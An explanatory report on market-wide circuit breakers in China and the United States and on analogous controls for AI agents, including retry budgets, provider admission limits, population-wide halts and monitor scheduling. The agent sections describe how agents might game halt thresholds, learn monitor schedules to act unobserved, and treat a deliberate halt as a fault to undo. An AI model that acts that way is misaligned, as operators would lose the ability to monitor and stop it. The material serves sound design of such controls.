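|---|---|---|
| One-minute intervals | 2,700 | 624 |
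| Jumps | 13 | 10 |
| Chance of a jump in a given minute | 0.48% | 1.60% |
| Average size of a jump | 0.08% | 0.21% |
| Contracts traded per minute | 52 | 81 |

Jumps became more likely as the index approached the threshold, even after the researchers allowed for volatility and liquidity. In a period without a circuit breaker, when the index also fell far enough to have triggered one, its distance from that level did not affect the likelihood of jumps. Ordinary volatility and the chance of a further price fall did not rise near the threshold, so the magnet effect appeared only in the jumps. Demand for immediate trades increased while the supply of orders hardly changed, which is consistent with traders hurrying to leave the market.

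The researchers had only ten jumps to study, and they left out everything after the first halt of each day. Their estimates therefore do not cover the fastest falls, from 5 to 7 per cent, when a magnet effect should have been strongest. The design made those falls especially dangerous because, after the first halt, a further drop of only 2.1 per cent from the reopening level would close the market for the day. The American thresholds of 1997, at 4.5 and 7.2 per cent, were almost as close together, and the market fell through both in one day.

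The market was also already under stress, and Guillaumie and colleagues suggest that introducing a fully public threshold at that point may have started a downward spiral. Hui Chen, one of the researchers behind the American model, told MIT Sloan that Chinese share prices normally move more than American ones, so China needed wider thresholds than the United States, not narrower ones. Jian and colleagues consider the rule more important because they see no major economic news in those days, though China's currency was weakening that week. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* concludes that the halts delayed price adjustments and increased volatility, in a market dominated by individual investors.

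### The United States, March 2020

The current American thresholds first halted trading during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the market fell to level 1 four times in ten days. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), written by a group of exchanges and trading firms, reconstructs the events. The table combines the report's timeline with the daily lows in the SEC's order.

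| Date | Halt began | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9.34 am | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9.35 am | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9.30 am | −12.2% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12.56 pm | −9.8% | −5.2% |

On 16 March the halt came one second after the market opened, before most S&P 500 stocks had completed their opening auctions. On all four days, every stock in the index reopened within 15 minutes of the end of the halt. Prices later fell below the 7 per cent level again on each day but never reached the 13 per cent level.

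The wider spacing between thresholds probably helped. After a fall of 7 per cent, the market would have had to lose another 6.5 per cent of its value to reach the second halt and 14 per cent to close for the day, so a trader who missed the first chance to sell could expect another. Luck may have helped too, since the market came within a percentage point of the second threshold on 16 March.

The working group concluded that the halts had calmed the market, but the SEC found the evidence inconclusive. Volatility usually drops after the first minutes of trading, so it would probably have dropped after the three morning halts anyway, and there was almost no trading before them for comparison. The SEC accepted that the halts had caused no apparent harm.

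Researchers also disagree about how well halts work. *Circuit breakers and market quality*, a study from the exchanges' trade body, found that traders held back just before the halts, and that selling pressure and trading costs eased afterwards. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found higher volatility and wider gaps between buying and selling prices immediately after trading reopened, but also more buying of the stocks that had fallen most. The increased buying is more relevant to a spiral, because it suggests that the pause brought in buyers where the market lacked them. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy observed that prices seemed to accelerate towards the threshold, which is known as the magnet effect. The working group offered what amounts to a counterexample from 11 March, when the index fell 6.07 per cent and then turned back without reaching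 the threshold.

None of this shows what would have happened without halts. The pandemic was a real economic shock, and central banks and governments announced support between the falls. Chen saw no obvious signs that the market was malfunctioning as it approached the thresholds, and thought it would probably have been fine without a pause. He would prefer regulators to look for direct evidence of disorderly trading rather than rely on the price level alone. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* offers a partial alternative, a halt that depends on volatility. This kind of halt reduced the magnet effect in a mathematical model.

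### When one market stops and another stays open

A halt in one market may send sellers to another, and traders may switch markets even if the circuit breaker covers both. Guillaumie and colleagues report Subrahmanyam's analysis of what happens when the circuit breaker covers both: prices vary more and liquidity improves on the smaller market, while the main market becomes less volatile and less liquid. They also cite Morris and others (1990), who concluded that uncoordinated halts are more likely to do harm than good because volatility and the demand for liquidity rise on the markets that stay open.

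Something like this happened on the nights before three of the March 2020 halts. Outside normal hours, E-mini futures could not trade more than 5 per cent below their previous close, and they reached that limit on 9, 12 and 16 March. SPY, a fund that follows the same index, had no such limit and kept trading. Its price moved across a 10 per cent range before the opening on 16 March, compared with 0.7 per cent on an average day in January. The trading firm Optiver, which has an interest in open markets, reports in *Market-wide circuit breakers* that the prices of the futures and the fund differed by more than 2 per cent at times that month. It also reports that their combined trading volume fell by nearly 90 per cent, so most of the lost futures trading does not seem to have moved elsewhere.

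In October 2020 the futures exchange widened its overnight limit to 7 per cent, in line with the stock market. It also now reopens futures five minutes before stocks after a level 1 or 2 halt, so that traders have a price to guide them in the auctions. During the earlier halts, the exchange had stopped futures trading manually after hearing the announcement on a conference call. Across the four days, about 4,400 contracts traded in the minute or so this took.

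Another danger is that a halt on the main exchange can dry up trading on smaller exchanges that stay open. Guillaumie and colleagues studied 8,896 halts in Europe between April and December 2016, on 3,360 shares and funds, many of which also traded on smaller exchanges. Trading there dried up because investors waited for the main exchange to set a new price instead of rushing to sell. The researchers call this a "hidden" circuit breaker. On the exchange that halted, volatility was lower afterwards, but the gap between buying and selling prices was wider.

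*Circuit Breakers on the London Stock Exchange* (Brugler and Linton, 2014) found that suspending a share might not improve trading in that share, but in falling markets it helped stop poor trading conditions from spreading to others. Too many separate halts can have the opposite effect, because they break the links between related prices. On one day in August 2015, trading in 327 American exchange-traded funds was halted more than 1,000 times in total, according to BloombergQuint. While a fund was halted, traders could not buy it cheaply and sell the shares it held.

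## Circuit breakers for AI agents

A stock exchange can halt a market because every trade passes through the exchange. AI agents have no comparable central point, since their calls go to many providers and each agent's own software controls when it retries. A circuit breaker for agents may therefore be built into one agent or a company's shared connection, or run by a provider or the operator of a whole market.

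| Design | What it measures | Who acts | How activity resumes | Part of the loop it cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software circuit breaker | Share of recent calls that failed | The agent's software or a proxy | A trial call succeeds | All calls to the failing service |
| Randomized waiting | Number of failed attempts | The agent's software | The wait ends | Retries that arrive together |
| Retry budget | Retries as a share of new work | The agent's software or a proxy | New work earns new retries | The total number of retries |
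| Admission control and load shedding | Queue length, calls in progress or recent requests | The provider | The provider raises its limit in steps | Demand the service cannot finish in time |
| Reservations and congestion prices | Booked or current demand | The provider or market operator | The booked time comes or the price falls | Crowding and low-value demand |
| Tiered halt | Activity across many agents | The market operator | Someone has examined the cause | Any response, including forced sales |

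A circuit breaker close to the agent acts on little information, but its mistakes harm few others. Halting a whole population of agents can interrupt every response that feeds a cascade, but it also stops agents that were doing no harm.

### Software circuit breakers

In software, a circuit breaker sits between a client and a service and blocks calls when too many fail. The terms come from electrical circuits, so a closed breaker lets calls through and an open one stops them. The scheduler that Agyemang and colleagues built for coding agents includes a breaker that opens when at least half of the last 20 calls have failed, and then immediately rejects every call. After ten seconds it becomes half-open and lets one trial call through. The breaker closes if that call succeeds and opens again if it fails.

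A circuit breaker reacts faster when agents share it, because it collects results from all their calls. In the model with 100 agents and a capacity of 120 calls a minute, the stuck service receives about 228 calls a minute and fails 63 per cent of them. Each agent makes only 2.3 of those calls, so a breaker that tracks a single agent would need almost nine minutes to collect 20 results. A breaker on a connection shared by all 100 agents would collect them in about five seconds.

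Twenty calls are also a small sample. If 30 per cent of calls failed at random, more than 99 per cent of tasks would still succeed with up to three retries. But about one in every 21 sets of 20 calls would contain ten or more failures, and the breaker would then block a service that was doing useful work. A larger sample would cause fewer false alarms, but the breaker would react more slowly.

A shared breaker also releases all the agents at once. If it stays open for a minute and the agents hold their new tasks, 200 calls are waiting when it closes, and the service overloads again. Agyemang and colleagues reduce this risk by combining the breaker with an adjustable limit on simultaneous calls. Each error halves the limit, and each interval of normal response times raises it by half a call. A limit of ten drops to five after one error and needs ten normal intervals to recover.

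Their tests are among the few that include a breaker in a system of several agents. With 10 to 50 simulated agents on a simulated API, between 72 and 100 per cent of the agents failed without the scheduler, and at most 18 per cent failed with it. However, the tests provide almost no evidence of the breaker's own effect, because the researchers switched it off only together with the changing limit. With both off, one of 11 agents failed, compared with none when both were on. In another run of the same scenario, two of 11 failed with the complete scheduler, so a difference of one could easily be chance. The researchers also tried the scheduler on two real model servers, but those servers queued the calls of all ten agents without trouble, so the breaker was not needed.

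### Waiting before a retry

The standard advice is to make each wait longer than the last and to add a random amount, known as jitter. After fixed two-second retries had locked their 100 conversations out of a backup provider, Pandey and Singh adopted the rule

wait = min(30, 2ᵃ + u) seconds

where a is the number of earlier retries and u is a random number between 0 and 1. They then completed 750 switches between providers without a dropped connection, and concluded that such waiting is necessary and sufficient to prevent retry storms. But they had changed the backup provider as well. The lockout happened with a free Gemini account limited to 15 requests a minute, and the 750 switches went to Anthropic. The improvement may owe as much to the looser limit as to the waiting.

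The rule also does little to spread retries out. At the fifth retry, every client waits between 16 and 17 seconds. From the sixth, the formula exceeds the maximum, so every client waits exactly 30 seconds. Conversations that failed together would by then be only a few seconds apart, and 100 of them would send 200 requests a minute to a provider that accepts 15. They would still get through in turn if refused requests don't count towards the limit, but perhaps never if they do. Choosing the whole wait at random between 0 and 30 seconds would spread the requests much more evenly.

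In the compute model, waiting between retries can prevent a collapse but does not end one that has already started. When overload wastes 30 per cent of capacity, a one-minute fault that halves capacity leaves 58 failed calls. The service has room for 20 extra calls a minute, so it stays healthy if the agents spread those retries evenly over three minutes or more. Once the service has collapsed, each task still makes up to four calls, however long the agent waits between them, so the same 228 calls arrive every minute. Suddenly lengthening all the waits would reduce the number of calls arriving, but only until the postponed ones came due.

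In the simulations in *RetryGuard*, large numbers of retries continued for as long as the overload lasted, even with longer and random waits between them. Each request also took longer to succeed or fail.

### Retry budgets

A retry budget limits retries to a share of new work. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) explains that this is stricter than limiting attempts per task, because when many tasks fail at once, each can still use all its attempts. In the compute model, a limit of four calls per task permits up to 400 calls a minute, while a retry budget of 10 per cent permits 110.

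That budget frees the stuck service. Since 110 is below the capacity of 120, the overload and the waste end within a minute. About 128 tasks are then waiting for a retry. If the agents keep them and retry ten a minute, they clear the backlog in 13 minutes. If the deadlines are too short for that, the agents have to abandon about 118 tasks. Even then, the budget has prevented as many losses as it caused after seven or eight minutes, because the stuck service was permanently losing 16 tasks a minute.

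A retry budget of 25 per cent would fail, because 125 calls exceed the capacity and the waste continues. The right budget depends on how much spare capacity the service has, which the agents usually don't know. Budgets also compound when software retries at several levels. If an agent, its tool and the tool's software kit each allow 10 per cent more calls than they receive, 100 tasks can produce about 133 calls (100 × 1.1³), and the service stays overloaded.

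A tight retry budget makes agents somewhat less reliable in normal conditions. Suppose agents have 100 tasks and 15 per cent of calls fail at random. With three retries per task, they finish practically every task, using about 118 calls. With a 10 per cent retry budget, only ten of the 15 failed tasks get another attempt, and 93 or 94 of the 100 finish.

*RetryGuard* aims to avoid this drawback by allowing retries unless failures persist. Its controller measures the share of requests that a service rejects. If that share stays above a threshold for a set time, the controller switches retries off but still lets first attempts through. One of its tests used a threshold of 20 per cent and a time of 30 seconds, and retries returned gradually once rejections fell. In the compute model, switching retries off would leave 100 calls a minute, and the service would recover at once.

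The researchers tested the controller on ordinary cloud services, not on AI agents. On an AWS application whose database was slow to expand, it cut retries from 2.09 per request under the default settings to 0.05. The share of requests that failed barely changed, from 19.8 to 18.8 per cent, so nearly all the retries had been useless. In a second application, it cut the peak number of running copies of the software from 616 to 209. A controller that reacted faster removed over 90 per cent of the unnecessary retries during light overload, but it also made more mistakes, raising the share of rejected requests under normal load from 1.0 to 5.3 per cent.

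### Limits set by the provider

Retry budgets work only if clients adopt them. A provider can protect itself by admission control (deciding how many requests to accept) or load shedding (refusing some requests so that it can serve the rest). Under the admission rule in *OpenPort Protocol* (2026), a specification for agents' access to tools, the server accepts a request if it has accepted fewer than a fixed number from the same key and network address in the last period. Otherwise it refuses the request and should return a waiting time. Only accepted requests count toward the limit, so agents cannot lock themselves out by retrying too early. But if the server gives every client the same waiting time, they will all retry together unless each adds a random delay.

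*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends separate limits for each customer, because one busy customer can fill a shared queue even when total demand is within the overall limit. It also recommends reserving some capacity for recovery work and limiting its rate, so that retries and new requests do not compete for all the capacity.

The right limit after a collapse is not obvious. The table shows how the stuck compute model behaves when the provider admits fewer new tasks but agents can still retry each admitted task up to three times.

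| New tasks admitted a minute | Calls a minute | Result | New tasks turned away before recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 228 | Stuck | – |
| 90 | Settles at 171 | Stuck | – |
| 84 | Below 120 after about 17 minutes | Recovers | About 270 |
| 60 | Below 120 in the second minute | Recovers | About 80 |

Before the fault, the service easily handled 100 tasks a minute. Now 90 are too many, because the overloaded service completes only 84 calls a minute and the other six tasks keep adding to the retries. Returning demand to its old safe level therefore won't bring recovery. Demand has to fall to what the service can complete while overloaded. A deeper cut also turns away fewer tasks in total, because it lasts much less time. Tracking each task individually makes both recoveries slower, at about 25 minutes and three minutes. The Markov model that Isaacs and colleagues use to find dangerous settings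 can also estimate how far an operator must reduce traffic for a service to recover within a chosen time.

The provider then has to release the waiting tasks slowly. If the 80 tasks it turned away all return in one minute, 180 calls arrive and the service collapses again. The service can handle only 20 extra tasks a minute, so releasing all 80 must take at least four minutes.

The calculation assumes that refusing new work is enough, but when agents run long sessions, those already admitted may sustain the overload on their own. *Bursts That Outlast Themselves* (2026) tested this on a single model server that keeps agents' earlier text in memory. The server stayed slow after a burst of agents had ended. In some runs, limiting new admissions did not restore its speed, but suspending some of the sessions in progress did. The study traces this remedy to Peter Denning's work on 1960s computers,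 which slowed drastically when active programs needed more memory than the machine had. The solution was to suspend programs until the rest fit in memory.

This result helps to answer whether agents that crowd one another out of a server's memory can keep it slow after the original cause has gone, a question that the memory experiments of Chen, Ye and colleagues left open. *Bursts That Outlast Themselves* also describes KAIROS, a scheduler designed to prevent the collapse by monitoring how much memory the sessions occupy. KAIROS uses hysteresis, meaning that it stops admitting sessions at one level of memory use and resumes at a lower one. The gap prevents it from switching back and forth and leaves spare memory for the sessions that return.

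A provider can also choose which calls to serve. According to Zhang and Wang, Mukherjee handled the extra load from retries by limiting the queue to 150 requests and refusing the least important first. Zhang and Wang tried serving the newest calls before the oldest. This can help when the wait in the queue is longer than the clients' timeout, because the oldest calls are then the ones whose clients are about to give up.

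### Reservations and congestion prices

Reservations prevent overload by setting in advance which agents may call and when. If the 100 agents each had one reserved call a minute, spread evenly, the service would have 20 calls a minute left for retries, and retries could never arrive in a wave. The provider would lose capacity whenever an agent did not use its reserved call. It would also need to know roughly how long each task takes, which is hard to predict for agents.

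A congestion price lets agents decide whether to use a resource. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, propose charging agents for the harm their use causes others. In the compute model, that harm appears abruptly. The first 120 calls harm nobody, but the 121st cuts the number the service completes from 120 to 84, so its price ought to be about 36 times that of a normal call. The provider would have to raise the price as demand approaches capacity, because raising it after the overload has begun would be too late.

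The effect of a price also depends on an agent's limits. An agent with a fixed budget makes fewer calls when the price rises, which reduces the load on the service. An agent with a deadline and plenty of money keeps calling, and the price falls hardest on agents with small budgets, however urgent their work. In a market, a forced seller will pay almost any fee to meet a margin call, while a buyer who can wait may not trade. Tomašev and colleagues suggest small taxes on transactions between agents to discourage floods of transactions, but acknowledge that such taxes have drawbacks.

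Wang and Saxena's simulated stock market illustrates the drawback for trading agents. Its independent buyers bought more shares the further the price fell below $100. If buyers had to pay a fee of 50 cents a share, the price would have to fall another 50 cents to attract the same number of them. A fee only on sales would slow agents that choose to sell, but not those that are forced to.

### Halts across a whole population

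Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind are mainly concerned that many limited agents could together acquire abilities that none has alone. They propose that such agents trade and cooperate inside a controlled market with circuit breakers that respond in steps.

The triggers are signs of trouble across the market, such as volatility, a rapid increase in transactions between agents, one group taking an unusual share of a resource, or agents creating new tools at an unusual rate. At first, the operator raises transaction costs or limits requests from the fastest agents or from one part of the market. The most severe step is to pause all non-essential activity. Every halt triggers an analysis of the anomaly, and full activity resumes only after someone has identified the problem and, if necessary, contained it. The proposal gives no numerical thresholds, and the researchers have not tested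 it.

Agents would stay paused until someone explains the fault, whereas a stock exchange normally reopens after a fixed time whether or not anyone understands the fall. Waiting for an explanation prevents a restart into the same fault, but agents cannot know when they can act again. An open-ended halt therefore gives a trader with a margin call much more reason to sell before trading stops than a five-minute halt does. The operator would have to decide quickly whether money transfers count as essential, because traders may need them to meet their obligations during the pause.

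*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends similar tiered breakers, triggered when agents' actions become unusually correlated or when many agents switch between marketplaces together. It also notes that when agents come from several organisations, no single organisation controls the whole system. A provider can cut off its own customers and an exchange can stop its own market, but neither can pause agents that move elsewhere. If one of three providers stops accepting calls, the other two receive the displaced traffic, as they would after an outage. A breaker that redirects agents to a backup must therefore limit how much traffic it sends there.

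Agents may also act before a halt takes effect. Traders who expect a halt may sell earlier, a pattern called the magnet effect on stock exchanges, and compute agents have a similar motive to use a service before its limits tighten. In the compute model, only 21 of the 100 agents have to start their next task a minute early to cause a collapse, because 121 calls then arrive. Tomašev and colleagues propose hiding monitoring details from agents to prevent such gaming. But careful agents cannot keep a sensible distance from a limit they don't know, and an agent that has experienced several halts might work out roughly where the limit is.

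Nagaraj and Lee analyse the related problem of how to schedule monitors that check agents at regular intervals. If ten monitors all check at the same moment every ten seconds, an agent goes unobserved for ten seconds between checks. Staggering the monitors cuts this gap to one second, but the agent can learn the schedule. If each monitor instead checks at a random moment within its own one-second slot, the agent can no longer time its actions precisely, and the gap is at most two seconds.

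Adding monitors does not necessarily reduce false alarms, because averaging does not remove the errors they share. If the errors of any two monitors have a correlation of 0.5, the average of ten monitors has 55 per cent of the error variance of a single one, and no number of monitors can bring it below 50 per cent. If all the monitors read the same log, an error in that log could lead them to halt the entire population of agents.

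The closest thing to a test of such containment is *Recursive Governance* (2026), a small simulation of 17 agents that depend on each other's output. Its rule blocks every agent downstream of a failure, so when one agent fails, six others are blocked. The simulation does not measure whether those six would have failed, so it does not show how much harm the precautionary halt would prevent. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured a circuit breaker's effect on a large population of agents run by different companies.

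AI agents may in future operate the breakers too. *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (Hochstein, 2026) considers a proposal to make agents the first to respond when software fails. Hochstein, an engineer who writes about outages, expects agents to repair many faults, but predicts that they will one day make a complex incident worse before any person joins in, and that engineers may have to fight agents that keep repeating a failed repair. This is a forecast, but it is still a reason to place responding agents under the same limits as other agents, since an agent told to restore service might treat a deliberate halt as the fault.

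### Stopping an agent in the middle of a task

Stopping agents can waste the work they have already done. Each coding agent that failed in the incident of April 2026 had used about 45,000 tokens. If a breaker stopped 100 such agents without saving their progress, repeating the work would take 4.5 million tokens, which would use all of a 500,000-token-per-minute allowance for nine minutes. The restarted agents would then compete with new work and could cause another overload. Agyemang and colleagues' scheduler saves an agent's state to disk before stopping it for exceeding its token budget. Tomašev and colleagues add that an operator must be able to trace and stop the tasks an agent has passed to others, and to restart them safely if the alarm was false.

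If a breaker cuts the connection after an agent sends a payment order, the agent may not know whether the payment went through, even if it saved its progress. If it sends the order again, it could pay twice. The usual protection is an idempotency key, a code that lets the server recognise a repeated request and carry it out only once.

*RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) tested whether AI agents use such keys properly after a timeout. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the prompt called an extra, unneeded key an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the prompt called it a "Candidate recovery key". Two other models in the same family made the right choice every time. The tasks were artificial, but such a large difference from a change of wording suggests that ordinary software, not the model, should choose the key.

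Intervening when a model predicts failure can make agents fail more often, even if the predictions are accurate. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to predict when an agent would fail. Given one failing and one successful run, it assigned the higher risk to the failing run about 94 per cent of the time. When it predicted failure, the system undid the agent's last action or added a warning. On a set of research questions, the least harmful version of this intervention cut the success rate of agents running MiniMax-M2.1 from 64 per cent to 38.5 per cent. Agents running GLM-4.7 had no drop in success rate under the version least harmful to them.

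The researchers derive a simple condition for when intervening helps. Let p be the share of tasks that would fail anyway, r the share of those that the intervention rescues, and d the share of otherwise successful tasks that it ruins. The success rate changes by

pr − (1 − p)d

and so improves only if p is greater than d/(r + d). In a simulated household, agents running Qwen-3-8B failed 89 per cent of the time. The intervention rescued about 12 per cent of the failures and ruined 56 per cent of the successes, which gives a threshold of 82 per cent. As the condition predicts, the agents did slightly better with it.

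These agents worked alone and did not share a scarce resource, so the rates don't carry over to a halt. The same condition applies, but it must also account for later tasks. Suppose that halting the stuck compute model would rescue 40 per cent of the failing tasks and ruin 10 per cent of the others. The halt would then rescue more current tasks than it ruined only if more than 20 per cent were failing. Only 16 per cent are, so it would ruin more than it rescued. But it may also free the service for every later task, and in a cascade that benefit can be much larger. A brief halt is therefore worth some ruined tasks if it ends the overload, but not if it leaves the service stuck.

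### Actions that nobody can undo

For harm that develops gradually, Nagaraj and Lee show that a breaker works if it can detect the problem and react before the agent crosses its limit. In their example, a trading agent's risk drifts up to its limit in 20 seconds, and the monitor needs about 35 readings to distinguish the drift from noise. At ten readings a second, it detects the drift in about 3.5 seconds, which leaves ample time to react. At one reading a second, it needs about 35 seconds, and by then the agent is already over the limit.

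Nagaraj and Lee reach a much bleaker conclusion about irreversible actions, such as sending a payment that nobody can recall. If such events occur at an average rate of Λ, the probability of at least one during a time T is

1 − e^(−ΛT)

If agents take an action on average one day in 1,000, the chance that they take it at least once in a year is 31 per cent. One proof shows that no intervention while the agents are running can change this figure, so more monitors, faster reactions and stricter thresholds do not help. The only way to change it is to remove the action from the agents' reach, for example by withdrawing their permission to make payments.

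The proof assumes that the action takes no time, so nobody can interrupt it, and that the rate Λ does not depend on anything the breaker does. Given the second assumption, the conclusion follows almost immediately. Nagaraj and Lee's simulation does not test the conclusion independently, because they programmed the irreversible events to occur at times the breaker could not affect.

They defend the assumptions by arguing that a halt helps only if it comes before the action, and that a monitor detects an instantaneous action only when it happens. This is convincing for an agent that deletes a database on an otherwise normal day, but much less so for a cascade, which usually gives some warning. Suppose that irreversible mistakes happen only during a cascade, at an average rate of one every ten hours. Over a ten-hour cascade, the probability of at least one is 63 per cent. If a breaker blocks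 irreversible actions after the first hour, the probability drops to less than 10 per cent. The breaker then changes Λ for the remaining nine hours, which the second assumption rules out.

Part of the disagreement is over what counts as prevention. A halt that withdraws the agents' permission to trade for ten minutes is effectively prevention, even though it happens while the agents are running. Nagaraj and Lee's result applies fully to breakers that only monitor agents, issue warnings or undo actions.

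Designers can also make the first assumption false. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that a monitor has a chance to cancel an action that takes time to become final. They count settlement delays and confirmation steps as prevention, because someone has to build them in beforehand. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends mandatory delays between an agent's decision and its effect on a market. A monitor that needs 3.5 seconds would have time to stop a bad order during a ten-second delay but not during a one-second delay.

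Delays can make a liquidity spiral worse if they apply to the wrong transactions. Delaying sales gives buyers time to arrive, but delaying transfers of cash and collateral keeps traders from meeting their margin calls. A mandatory delay on all transfers would give agents the problem that British pension schemes had in September 2022, when they struggled to move collateral quickly enough to meet margin calls.
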